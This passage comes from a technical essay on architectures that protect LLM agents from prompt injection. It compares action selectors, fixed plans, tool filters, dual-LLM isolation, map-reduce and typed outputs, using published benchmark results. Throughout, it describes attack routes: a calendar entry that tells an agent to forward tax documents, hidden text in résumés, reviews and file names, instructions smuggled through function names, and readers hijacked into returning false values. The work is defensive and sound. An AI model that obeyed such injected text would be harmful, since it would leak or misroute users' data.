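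The pattern does not protect the answer from malicious text in the data, because the model that writes the answer has to read the result. This is acceptable for the furniture shop as long as the knowledge base is the company's own. If the shop added product reviews, a reviewer could influence the answer. Either way, the writing model should have no tools, and its answer should stay out of the history that the selector reads.

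**Medication leaflets.** Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. They treat the leaflets as trustworthy because the industry is heavily regulated. The danger is that a user gets the chatbot to say something unlawful. Depending on the country, it may be barred from discussing competitors or adding anything not in the leaflet, and even "go see a doctor" could count as medical advice.

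In the stricter version, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the system displays them word for word. This is close to an action selector whose list consists of the leaflet's passages. Every sentence displayed comes from the leaflet, but patients have to work out for themselves how the passages answer their question. In the friendlier version, a model summarises those passages without having seen the question. The summary is easier to read, but it can't address the patient's particular worry. Its wording is also no longer guaranteed to be the leaflet's, and a model can summarise badly. In both versions, the user's prompt can still manipulate the search, for example into leaving out the contraindications.

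**Diagnosis.** The second medical chatbot sits between a patient and a doctor. The model summarises the patient's symptoms and searches a database with them. If the search finds no suitable answer, the model asks the doctor. It then explains the diagnosis to the patient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the database and the doctor, and want to stop a patient's prompt from corrupting that explanation. They consider three versions of the chatbot.

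The first design deletes the patient's prompt but keeps the summary of symptoms, so the explanation omits anything the patient said that isn't in the summary. An injection can also pass through the summary, because the model reads the prompt when it writes the summary. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice an obvious injection, but attackers can hide text in invisible characters.

The second version deletes the summary as well. The patient's words can no longer reach the model that writes the explanation, so the explanation can't respond to them. If the patient mentioned being frightened of a particular disease, the explanation won't mention that disease unless the doctor did. An injection can still distort the summary sent to the database or the doctor.

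The third version keeps the summary but replaces free text with fixed fields, such as the site of the pain and its duration in days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this prevents injection and preserves most of the usefulness, provided that symptoms fit a rigid format. Patients can still report false symptoms, as they can to a human doctor. Fitting symptoms into the format is a harder problem, because the designer may not have included a field for an unusual one.

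## Fixing the plan before any data is read

An action selector can open a user's calendar, but it can't write an email about what the calendar contains, because its model never reads a result. Plan-then-execute allows this. The model still chooses every action from the request alone, but tool results can now supply values for those actions:

1. The planner receives the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request. It has not read any untrusted data.
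2. It writes an ordered list of tool calls. It writes in the values that the request supplies, and leaves a blank for any value that has to come from an earlier result.
3. An executor runs the calls in that order and fills each blank from the results so far, often by having a model write the missing value.
4. The executor stops after the last call and refuses any call that isn't in the plan.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGuard*, write a run of an agent as

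t¹(a¹), t²(a²), …, tⁿ(aⁿ),

where each t is a tool and each a is the set of arguments it receives. In the ordinary loop, an injection adds the attacker's calls to this sequence. Under plan-then-execute, the trusted text determines n and every t, and tool results can reach only the arguments that the planner left blank. An and colleagues store the plan as a graph, with an arrow from one call to another if the second needs the first one's result. Their full system also admits extra read-only calls during the run, so it is looser than the pattern described here.

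### Sending a schedule to the boss

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" as their example. The plan has two calls:

1. Read the calendar for today.
2. Send an email to John Doe's work address, with the body left blank.

Suppose one of today's entries is a stranger's invitation that contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents. The plan has no file search and no second email, so the executor won't run either, even if the model that writes the body follows the instruction. But the invitation could still change what the boss reads by making the model leave out a meeting, add a link, or ask the boss, in the user's name, to approve a payment. The plan can't prevent this, because the body has to come from the calendar. Limiting the damage from altered arguments takes further measures.

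The recipient is fixed only if the planner already knows the address. The request contains a name but no address, so the address has to come from a trusted source, such as a user profile that the system gives the planner. If the agent has to search old emails for it, the address becomes another blank, and a stranger who once wrote under the name John Doe could fill it.

### Making the executor follow the plan

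*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes executors that range from a simple loop in ordinary code, which runs the steps in order, to a complete ReAct agent, which receives each step as a goal and works out the details itself.

Fixing the plan in advance can fail to protect an agent if no software enforces the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a planner that passes its plan to a generic ReAct executor without such enforcement. The executor reads tool results and chooses its next call as usual, and the plan is only more text in its context. An injection can override that text just as it can override the user's request.

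If a step needs a model, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving it only the tool for that step. In their example, the agent first calculates a total cost and then emails the result. The email tool is unavailable during the calculation, so an injection at that point can't make the agent send anything. Once the tool is available in the second step, code still has to ensure that the email goes only to the planned recipient.

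They also suggest an optional verifier (a person, another model or a program) that checks the plan before it runs. This is a good time to check, because no untrusted data has influenced the plan yet. But a person who approves "send an email to John Doe" at this stage hasn't seen what the email will say.

### The tool filter, a weaker version

The tool filter, which Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo in 2024, fixes only which tools the agent can use. Before reading any untrusted data, the model selects the tools relevant to the user's request from the full list. The system disables the others, and the agent then works in the ordinary loop. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, for example, the model can keep the tool that reads email and drop the one that sends it.

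The filter fixes which tools the agent can use, but not how often it uses them, in what order or with what values. For the schedule request, it has to leave the email tool available. The table shows what an injection in the calendar could then do if the model follows it.

| Attacker's goal | Ordinary loop | Tool filter | Fixed plan, address known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
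| Send a second email to an outsider | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Change the recipient of the user's email | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Change the body of that email | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In the original test, with GPT-4o as the agent, the filter nevertheless lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. Without a defence, the rate was 47.7% or 57.7%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Utility under attack rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that many user tasks in the benchmark only read data, whereas the attacker usually needs a tool that changes something.

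They also say when the filter fails:

- The model can't list the tools in advance if the result of one call determines what it has to do next.
- The tools for the user's task may be enough for the attack as well, which is true of 17% of the test cases.
- If the user gives the agent several tasks without resetting its context, an injection can tell the agent to wait until a later task makes the right tools available. AgentDojo did not test this.

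A hotel listing can also contain an instruction for the model to always recommend that hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues note that even stricter forms of isolation would not stop this.

Attacks succeeded in about 47 of the 629 cases (7.5%), while the 17% amounts to about 107 cases. If the model always selected exactly the tools it needed, the filter left those 107 cases open, and more than half of them were safe only because the attack failed for some other reason. A better attack could then raise the success rate to 17% without getting past the filter. The filter also lost most of its usefulness in a 2026 test on tasks that needed tools the model had not foreseen.

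### Planning without observations to save tokens

Researchers first studied this kind of planning for reasons unrelated to security. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) designed *ReWOO* ("reasoning without observation") to reduce the amount of text a model has to process, because providers charge for it by the token. In ReWOO, a planner writes all the steps at once and names each future result, for example E1, so that later steps can refer to it. Workers run the tools and store the results under those names. A solver then reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

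In the ordinary loop, the model receives the whole history again at every step. Let Q, C and S be the lengths of the question, the instructions and the worked examples in the prompt, and let T, A and O be the lengths of each thought, action and observation. Over k steps, the model reads

k(Q + C + S) + Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} (k − j)(T_j + A_j + O_j)

tokens. ReWOO makes one call to the planner and one to the solver, so it reads about

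2Q + 2C + S + Σ_{j=1}^{k} (P_j + E_j),

where P and E are the lengths of each planned step and its result. If the steps are of similar length, the loop's cost grows with the square of k and ReWOO's grows in proportion to k.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public question-answering benchmarks, using GPT-3.5. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several lookups, average token use fell from 9,795 to 1,986, while accuracy rose from 40.8% to 42.4%. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 4.4 points, but its scores for the six benchmarks give an average gain of 2.6 points. The larger figure is close to the relative improvement. By either figure, planning before seeing any tool output did not lower average accuracy on these tasks.

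Xu and colleagues found this surprising and examined 100 failures of each method on HotpotQA. Some failures had more than one cause.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 76 | 51 |
| The tool found nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of context | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong answer from good evidence | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous or outdated question | 17 | 17 |

After a bad result, ReAct often kept switching back and forth between tools until it ran out of space. ReWOO couldn't get stuck this way, but it also couldn't change its plan when a search returned nothing useful. One of its plans was to look a person up on Wikipedia and then ask a model to extract the person's age from the article, which didn't contain it. On HotpotQA, 30.4% of ReWOO's answers matched the correct answer exactly, compared with 32.2% of ReAct's.

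In another test, every tool returned only a message that it had found no evidence. ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. ReWOO was more robust than ReAct, as Xu and colleagues say, but the same model answered 37.8% of the questions correctly without tools, so following a plan whose every step had failed was much worse than having no plan.

The limitation is clearest in a household simulation where the agent has to find a vase and put it in a safe. The room has more than twenty drawers, shelves and cabinets, and the planner has no information about which one holds the vase. Its plan has to search all of them, whereas ReAct can stop looking once it finds the vase.

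These results are from 2023, when the model's context window was only 4,096 tokens, so current agents should loop and run out of context less often. The benchmark tasks were also limited to answering questions, without consequential actions, so a failed plan produced a wrong answer rather than a half-finished purchase.

### What the plan cannot foresee

Agents that take actions run into more obstacles, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around them. A shop asks the user to log in at checkout. A bank emails a one-time password before it will approve a payment above $500. A download fails because the folder doesn't exist, or a code repository rejects an upload until the agent has fetched the latest changes. In each case, a tool result calls for a step that the user didn't mention, and the agent should take it. A fixed plan contains no tool call for that step,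 just as it contains none for an attacker's instruction.

The general problem with fixing a plan in advance, according to *ActGuard* (2026), is that later actions depend on feedback that doesn't exist when the agent starts. Its design predicts only the names of plausible tools for the next step, and doesn't treat that short list as binding.

AgentDojo largely fails to measure how much usefulness an agent loses by fixing its plan in advance. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring the agent to plan during the run. They designed all 60 tasks in AgentDyn to require it. Ma and colleagues class 18 of those 60 as fully specified, 30 as parameter-open and 12 as action-open. In the first two groups, 48 tasks in all, the user names the action, but the agent still needs steps that a plan made from the request alone would probably miss. A designer who has classified a request therefore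 knows what the data is supposed to decide, but not whether the task will need extra steps, such as entering a password for a shop.

Having a plan also helps an agent, which offsets some of the lost usefulness. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested web agents on 158 hard tasks, five times each. Agents with a plan they couldn't update succeeded more consistently than single agents that revised theirs. Those that revised their plans often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as complete too early. This is only weak evidence for fixing the list of tool calls, because a web agent normally has to read each page to decide where to click, whatever its plan says. But it does suggest that being able to replan is less useful than it seems if the model replans badly.

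### A database agent and an email assistant

How much usefulness an agent loses when its plan is fixed depends on the task. The database agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss normally reads the rows its query returns, revises the query and repeats until it judges the data sufficient. With a fixed plan, it writes the query and the plotting program once, and no model reads the rows.

A request to show the distribution of salaries in a department is easy to plan beforehand, because one query and one chart are enough. Asking which of two products has the better sales outlook is harder, because the model has to select the relevant tables in advance and can't detect that one product has only two months of data. If a department's name is stored in an unexpected form, the query returns nothing and the program draws an empty chart. Only the user can then judge whether the query answered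 the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking the user for feedback on the quality of the answer. That works for an empty chart, but a user who can't read SQL may not notice that a plausible chart shows the wrong data.

They expect much less loss for an assistant that handles email and a calendar. In their view, untrusted data should very rarely determine which actions such an assistant takes or in what order. They give three sample requests:

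- "What is the current status of Project A?" needs a search and a summary, both of which the planner can write down immediately.
- "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week" needs an unknown number of emails to people the planner can't yet name, so the plan must be able to repeat a step.
- A request to reply to an email with the information its sender wants needs the agent to read the email, search the mailbox and send a reply. The calls are predictable, but the email determines what the agent searches for.

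The third request also shows that a plan can fit a task well without making it safe. An attacker's email can make the assistant search for something confidential and hide it in the reply, using only the three planned calls.

The expectation of little loss comes without measurements and depends on the assistant having a "sufficiently rich and flexible plan". It seems right for an assistant that only searches, summarises and replies, but less plausible for one that must also collect an invoice from a website or accept an invitation through a link, as in some AgentDyn tasks.

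### Why longer tasks suffer more

A simple calculation shows how the loss grows with the length of a task. Suppose each step has a probability p of requiring an action that isn't in the plan, and that the steps are independent. The plan then survives all n steps with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 10% chance of breaking the fixed plan, the plan works for 73% of three-step tasks and 48% of seven-step tasks. The 10% is illustrative, but the lengths are realistic, since tasks average 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and 7.1 in AgentDyn.

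Obstacles tend to cluster, so treating them as independent is a simplification. A shop that requires a login blocks every later step of the purchase until the agent logs in. Checkouts often need something extra, while reading a calendar hardly ever does. If obstacles fall mostly on the same few tasks, more tasks finish than the formula predicts for the same average rate. In the extreme case, where one task in ten meets an obstacle at every step and the others meet none, 90% finish regardless of length.

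The value of p depends heavily on the choice of tasks, as the two benchmarks show. In AgentDojo, 91 of 97 tasks need no planning during the run, which corresponds to a p of about 1.8% per step. At that rate, a fixed plan would work for 88% of seven-step tasks. It would work for no AgentDyn task, because the benchmark's designers put an obstacle in every one. A developer therefore has to estimate p from the requests the agent actually receives.

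Surviving also doesn't guarantee success. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, under attack and without any defence, completed all of the two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. A fixed plan causes further failures, although it may prevent a few of these by keeping the model on course.

### How failure shows in the logs

An agent that follows a fixed plan can fail without an error message at the end, because it may run every call and still not do the job. A developer can look for these signs in runs with no attack:

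- A call returns an error, and the next call runs anyway with the error message in one of its blanks.
- A search returns nothing, but the final answer is confident.
- All the calls finish, but nothing has changed: no order exists, because the shop was waiting for a login.
- The executor repeatedly refuses the same tool on the same kind of request.
- The run ends with a question to the user. This was so common in AgentDyn that Li and colleagues added an instruction to complete tasks without asking for confirmation.
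- The user sends the same request again in different words.

Repeated refusals can mean that the plan is too narrow or that it has blocked an attack. If the agent tries to call the login tool at checkout in many users' runs, the plan is probably too narrow. If it tries to call the email tool in one run after reading a product review, the developer should read the review before adding anything to the plan.

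### Remedies that keep the plan fixed

Some of these failures are avoidable without letting the model choose new actions after reading a result.

The simplest remedy is a richer plan. If a shop always requires a login, the planner can include one from the start, provided that the developer has described the requirement in the tool's documentation. The planner may also need to be told to look for such requirements. *PIVOT* (2026) prompts the agent to write down the information it needs, the tool for each step, which steps depend on which, what a successful result looks like and what to do if a step fails. PIVOT doesn't lock the plan afterwards, but the same prompt would suit a planner whose plan is locked. Code can then compare each result with the one the plan describes. For example, if a search should return at least one invoice but returns none, the executor can stop before it sends an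 empty email to the accountant.

Looping over a list solves the problem of the vacation notice. The plan is to find the user's regular collaborators and then send each of them the same message. The data determines how many emails go out and to whom, but the message and the action stay fixed. The loop needs an upper limit. It would be better to identify collaborators by whom the user has written to than by counting recent emails, because a stranger could get onto the list by writing often.

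Planned fallbacks handle the most common errors. The planner can tell the executor to retry after a timeout, create a missing folder, or search the past year if the past month contains nothing. Code should decide whether a fallback applies by checking for an error code or an empty list, because a model that reads the error message can be fooled by it. Each fallback still allows some branch steering, and the risk is greater in programs with many branches, so a fallback shouldn't be more dangerous than the step it replaces.

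In the calculation above, fallbacks that covered half of the unplanned needs would reduce p from 10% to 5% and raise the share of seven-step tasks that survive from 48% to 70%. The other half will usually be harder to cover, since the planner has to anticipate each problem.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a replanning loop for errors, in which the planner considers the failure and writes new steps. This handles far more cases, but if the planner reads the failed result, a stranger's text can again influence which actions it chooses. An agent that has to keep its plan fixed can instead stop, show the user what happened and wait for a new request. The user may then ask it to log in and try again. The planner should start that request with a fresh context so that it doesn't read the failed run's results before writing the new plan.

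## Letting an isolated model read the untrusted text

Under a fixed plan, some model still has to read the calendar before it can write the email to the boss, and the planner can't use tool results to choose its next action. The dual LLM pattern separates the planner, which chooses actions and calls tools, from an isolated reader, which processes untrusted data and has no tools. Because the planner never reads untrusted data, it can keep choosing actions after the tools start returning results.

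### Two models and some ordinary code

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the pattern for a personal assistant that could, for example, update his to-do list with the action items from someone's latest email. Besides the two models, it needs a controller, which is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores the results and talks to the user. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the three work together like this:

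1. The planner asks for the latest email and names the result $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the text of the email into the reader's prompt.
3. The reader writes a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner that it is ready.
4. The planner writes a message to the user that contains the name $VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays the message.

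The planner has read neither the email nor the summary. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents, the isolated model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for searching or sending, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary.

A bad summary can still do harm. Willison wants the controller to display only links and image addresses that match an approved list, to keep the isolated model from leaking private data through them. Even without links, the summary could persuade the user to copy a block of scrambled text into the attacker's website. Neither this pattern nor the action selector stops an injection that the user pastes into the request.

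Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried most about mistakes in the code. If a feature added later lets the reader's text reach the planner, the separation no longer protects the planner. Passing the text through more models doesn't make it safe either, because a hostile document can make the reader output an injection for the next model.

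The planner doesn't have to write its whole plan at the start. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the pattern to agents that operate a computer, also describes a version in which the planner writes one line per turn and saves each result for later. Planning this way helps only if the planner receives information from the results, which the pattern allows through two channels.

### Passing on a value without opening it

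Names such as $VAR1 are references. The planner can put a reference into the arguments of a tool call, but only the controller can replace it with the text it stands for. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a reader finds an email address in an untrusted document, and the planner passes the reference to the sending tool without receiving the address itself. References keep injected instructions away from the planner but don't ensure that the values are correct, so a hostile document can still supply a false address. In an example by Dongol, the reader copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

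Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, worked out which tasks an agent can complete with references alone. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the agent's data is d, leaving out calls to models. The task is data-independent if

⋂_{d∈D} ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, and the planner can do it by passing on a reference. Sending a summary of them is too, but it also takes a reader. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the right actions differ from one mailbox to another.

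Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that need only references, 51 that also need a reader, and 20 that are data-dependent. Li and colleagues counted only 6 tasks in the same benchmark that require planning during the run, so the share of data-dependent tasks depends a good deal on the definition.

They also measured how much references reduce the agent's usefulness, with GPT-4o as the planner and no additional security rules. The averages below cover the benchmark's four environments.

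| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 84.3% | 152 |
| References only, no reader | 46.5% | 0 |
| References, a reader, and permission for the planner to open a value | 60.6% | 21 |

The design in the last row is less strict than Willison's pattern. When the planner opens a value, the text enters its context, and the 21 attacks succeeded because nothing then restricted the planner's actions. Some of the usefulness was lost because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With extra security rules, replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised the score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. A current model would probably lose less, but no model can reliably complete a task that depends on the data if it gets no information about that data.

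### Answers the planner may read

Willison made one exception to the rule that the planner never reads the reader's output. If the reader sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and then pass it to the planner. An output with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, which is one bit for a yes or no and three bits for a choice among eight categories.

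Costa and colleagues use this channel for the meeting request:

1. The controller fetches the three emails and stores them.
2. A reader answers whether any of them asks for a meeting, with an output that can only be true or false.
3. The planner opens this answer.
4. If it is true, a reader extracts the date, time and participants, which the planner doesn't open.
5. The planner passes the reference to the calendar tool.

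A hostile email can make the reader return "true" and report a meeting that doesn't exist, but it can't make the planner send money, because the planner receives only one bit and its response to either value was already fixed. Costa and colleagues say a Boolean on its own is "unlikely" to lead to an injection, and they leave it to the system's security policy whether one bit may influence a consequential action. They didn't test this channel.

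The number of bits adds up if the planner asks several questions. For answers with k₁, k₂, …, kₙ possible values, the total is at most

Σᵢ log₂ kᵢ.

A planner can get a lot of information about a text through yes-or-no questions if there is no limit on how many it can ask. A designer who relies on keeping the channel small therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer.

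Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow four types of output: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list that the developer has checked. The reader can return several of these at once in a record they call a handoff. They keep any list in the handoff short to prevent "decoding attacks", presumably because a long list of numbers could spell out a message, one letter per number.

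Most model providers can force an output to match a schema, and *SPA* (2026) uses this feature for readers that have no tools and no memory of the plan. It also instructs them to return an explicit failure value, if the schema has one, when the inputs don't contain the answer. This is worth copying because a reader that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to guess when the text doesn't contain the answer, and the planner can't distinguish that guess from a finding. But a schema protects the planner only if every field the planner can read has a restricted type, since even one "comments" field would let ordinary text reach it.

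Lists can also contain actions. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the isolated model choose among tasks such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This handles some action-open requests, but a hostile email can trigger any action on the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* acknowledges that the dual LLM pattern has no solution when the untrusted text has to specify the sequence of actions, as with a to-do list on a web page.

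### One reader per document

If one reader processes twenty documents together, a hostile one can change what the reader reports about the other nineteen. Map-reduce prevents this by giving each document its own reader. The name comes from a method for processing large data sets on many computers. In the "map" step, each reader turns its document into a small result, and the "reduce" step combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two safe ways of combining them:

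- Ordinary code combines the results with an operation that a single false input can't distort much.
- A model with tools combines them, but code first checks that each result can't contain an instruction, for example by accepting only numbers.

When code combines the results, the choice of operation matters. Suppose five honest reviews give a product scores of 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and a hostile review adds a 0. The mean falls from 7.8 to 6.5, while the median falls only from 8 to 7.5.

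Suppose a user asks the agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. Each reader returns "true" if its file is an invoice and "false" if not. The agent collects the files marked "true", and another model writes and sends the email. An injection can get its own file sent to accounting, but an attacker could also do that by making the file look like an invoice. The injection can't add someone else's file or remove a genuine invoice. The model that sends the email must not read the attachments, or the injection reaches a model with tools.

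**Product reviews.** A shopping assistant recommends toasters based on customer reviews. Each reader notes whether its review supports statements from a fixed list, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and code adds up the results. A review containing an injection can make its reader mark every favorable statement as supported, but a dishonest review can do the same without an injection. Neither can change the results for a competing toaster. Map-reduce doesn't stop someone from changing the ranking by posting hundreds of reviews. The recommendation also omits anything the list doesn't cover, so if the list has no entry for safety, it leaves out reports that the toaster caught fire. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the categories, which helps users who don't know what to look for in a toaster.

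**Résumés.** A recruiter wants the best candidates for a job. A model writes the criteria, and each reader scores one résumé or reduces it to fields such as years of experience and highest degree. A candidate who hides an instruction in white text can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's. They can still take an honest candidate's place on a shortlist of five.

Recruiters also want to know why a candidate ranks highly. The planner can write a template with blanks, such as "Candidate X has Y more years of experience than the next one," and a small program that calculates Y from the readers' answers. The recruiter gets a readable comparison, and no résumé text reaches the planner. But the template can cover only qualities the planner chose in advance, and a hijacked reader can still report twenty years of experience that the candidate doesn't have. Showing the résumé passage behind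 each number would let the recruiter check it.

### Sorting a folder

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss a file assistant, which is useful for comparing patterns because several of them fit it. The user asks the assistant to sort all the files in the Downloads folder into categories. An attacker controls the name and contents of at least one file.

| Design | What the assistant can do | What a hostile file can do |
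|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | Sort by properties the developer foresaw, such as file type or date | Nothing through the model, which never reads it |
| Fixed plan | Read the files, if the planner can foresee which commands it will need | Change which files the planned commands act on, and where those files go |
| One reader per file | Judge each file's contents against a list of categories | Get itself put in the wrong folder |

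The fixed plan offers limited protection here because an attacker can still control the arguments of the planned commands. Even if the plan contains only "find" and "move", an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Suppose the folder contains 200 files and the assistant sorts them into eight categories:

1. The planner reads the request, and writes the eight categories and the instructions for the readers.
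2. Code numbers the files from 1 to 200 and starts one reader for each, which makes 200 reader calls.
3. Each reader returns one of the eight categories. Code rejects any other output.
4. Code moves each file into the folder for its category.

Using numbers keeps the untrusted file names away from the planner. The readers cannot name files either, because each returns only a category, and the code already tracks which file that category belongs to.

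Each file's label can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the planner. All 200 labels together can carry 600 bits, but a hostile file can affect only its own three, which decide only where that file goes. If code moves the files and the planner never reads the individual labels, none of these bits reach the planner. An attacker who plants 60 files can misplace those 60, but the other 140 are unaffected.

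A misplaced file can still do harm. If one of the eight folders syncs to a shared drive, text in a hostile file can lead the model to put it there, which shares it with the user's colleagues. If another program empties the "temporary" folder every night, text in a file can prevent its deletion by leading the model to choose a different category. It is safest to use categories that trigger no action beyond sorting.

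The 200 calls need not be expensive. If each file has 2,000 tokens and the instructions have 300, the readers process 200 × 2,300 = 460,000 tokens, and they can run at the same time. The ordinary loop rereads its history at every step, so if it opened one file per step, it would reread 2,000 × (199 × 200)/2, or about 40 million tokens. However, providers usually charge less for text the model has processed before.

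This design hurts the assistant's judgement more than its speed. The planner chooses the categories without knowing what the folder contains, so if half the files belong to a language course, they may all end up under "other". A reader could propose better categories, but its proposals are free text, so the controller should let the user pick from them. The readers also can't compare files, so they can't tell which of three drafts is the latest or whether a photo is a duplicate.

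Some requests don't fit a predefined list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a user who wants their music files renamed by artist and title. No developer can list every song, so the system has to pass the titles by reference from the music service to the rename command. Code should then check that a title can't move the file to another folder or overwrite an existing file.

### A name is already a message

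A coding agent needs documentation for the libraries it uses, and an attacker can hide instructions in that documentation. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design, an isolated model converts the documentation into a formal description of the library's functions, with each name limited to 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only that description. They also consider asking the programmer to confirm every sensitive action, but this is tiresome and easy to get around. A hijacked agent could write an import of a malicious package into the code and wait for the programmer to install it. The agent could also read only trusted documentation while it performs sensitive actions, but this limits it severely.

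A function name usually consists of letters, digits and underscores, which makes 26 + 26 + 10 + 1 = 63 symbols. A name of 30 characters can therefore carry about

30 × log₂ 63 ≈ 179 bits,

compared with three for a category in the file assistant. That is enough for a short phrase in plain English. Willison made up a 29-character function name that reads as an order to delete files for the sake of compliance. A library with 40 functions has 40 such names, or over 7,000 bits, before counting the names of their parameters.

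It is unclear whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in a function name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive strict formatting, and they may well be right in most cases, but this is a guess about how models behave, and the design no longer guarantees it. The designer could restore the guarantee by having code replace the names with numbers. The planner would receive function 17, its parameter types and a purpose from a fixed list, such as "opens a file", and code would put the real name back into the finished program.

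Numbers would make the agent even less useful. Without explanations or examples, it already can't read that a function expects seconds rather than milliseconds, that the program must close a connection afterwards, or that a newer function has replaced an old one. It may discover some of this by running tests, provided the error messages don't come from the untrusted library. The agent also can't tell from the formal description whether the library is malicious, because a harmful package can have ordinary function names.

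### Tests of typed outputs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without their four output types. They chose tasks in which the planner has to learn something from the untrusted data, so references alone would not be enough.

The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store, for a product that matches a request. A reader scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on its relevance. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The scheduling agent negotiates a meeting by email. Its reader turns the other person's messages into a list of predefined one-hour slots, and the calendar receives a description of the meeting as a reference.

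The bug-fixing agent is more elaborate, because a bug report is hard to reduce to numbers. The reader returns the kind of bug from a list of 52, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, a role and two line numbers. A model that has not read the report uses this handoff to write three plans in ordinary language. Another model reads the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The agent that fixes the bug then receives the handoff and that plan. This gives the agent advice in full sentences, and although the report can influence which plan the agent gets, it contributes no words to the plan.

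| Agent | Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, typed outputs | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains, three of 500 shopping requests and one of 100 meetings, are noise. Typed outputs did not measurably reduce these two agents' usefulness, because a few numbers or time slots contain almost everything the planner needs. But the bug-fixing agent solved about 81 of 180 bugs instead of 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the role of natural language in bug reports. Their handoff also took considerable trial and error on a separate set of 52 bugs, and a developer would have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

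The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the design rules out most of the attacks tested. In the shopping test, for example, the injection told the agent to leave the page rather than trying to make the reader return false scores. Jacob and colleagues treat misleading values as a separate kind of attack, which their method doesn't prevent. The shopping planner also reads the rest of the product page, so the protection assumes that the seller's own description is honest. On a marketplace with unknown sellers, an isolated model would need to read that text too.

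The bug-fixing handoff shows that counting bits doesn't fully capture the risk. In a repository with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, one suspicious place takes 35 bits: 12 for the file, 3 for its role and 10 for each of two line numbers. Five places and the general fields carry about 182 bits, slightly more than a 30-character function name. But the handoff can't spell out an instruction the way a function name can, because the planner interprets each number as a place in the code. An attacker can still use those bits to send the agent to the wrong file, which wastes its time and may lead to a bad fix.

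In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later let the reader send the planner a short free-text hint at each step. The reader follows the planner's progress, including what it has already found, so each hint only has to supply what is missing. A detector blocks suspicious hints, and the planner's prompt includes a warning not to treat hints as commands.

On 232 bug-fixing tasks with injections in the bug reports, GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% without a defence and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. With an isolated reader that could send nothing back, it completed none, because the planner didn't know which bug to fix. Letting the reader send hints of up to 100 characters raised the completion rate to 62.5%, and none of the standard attacks succeeded. Hints worked less well on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 90.5%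 to 66.7% even with a 200-character limit.

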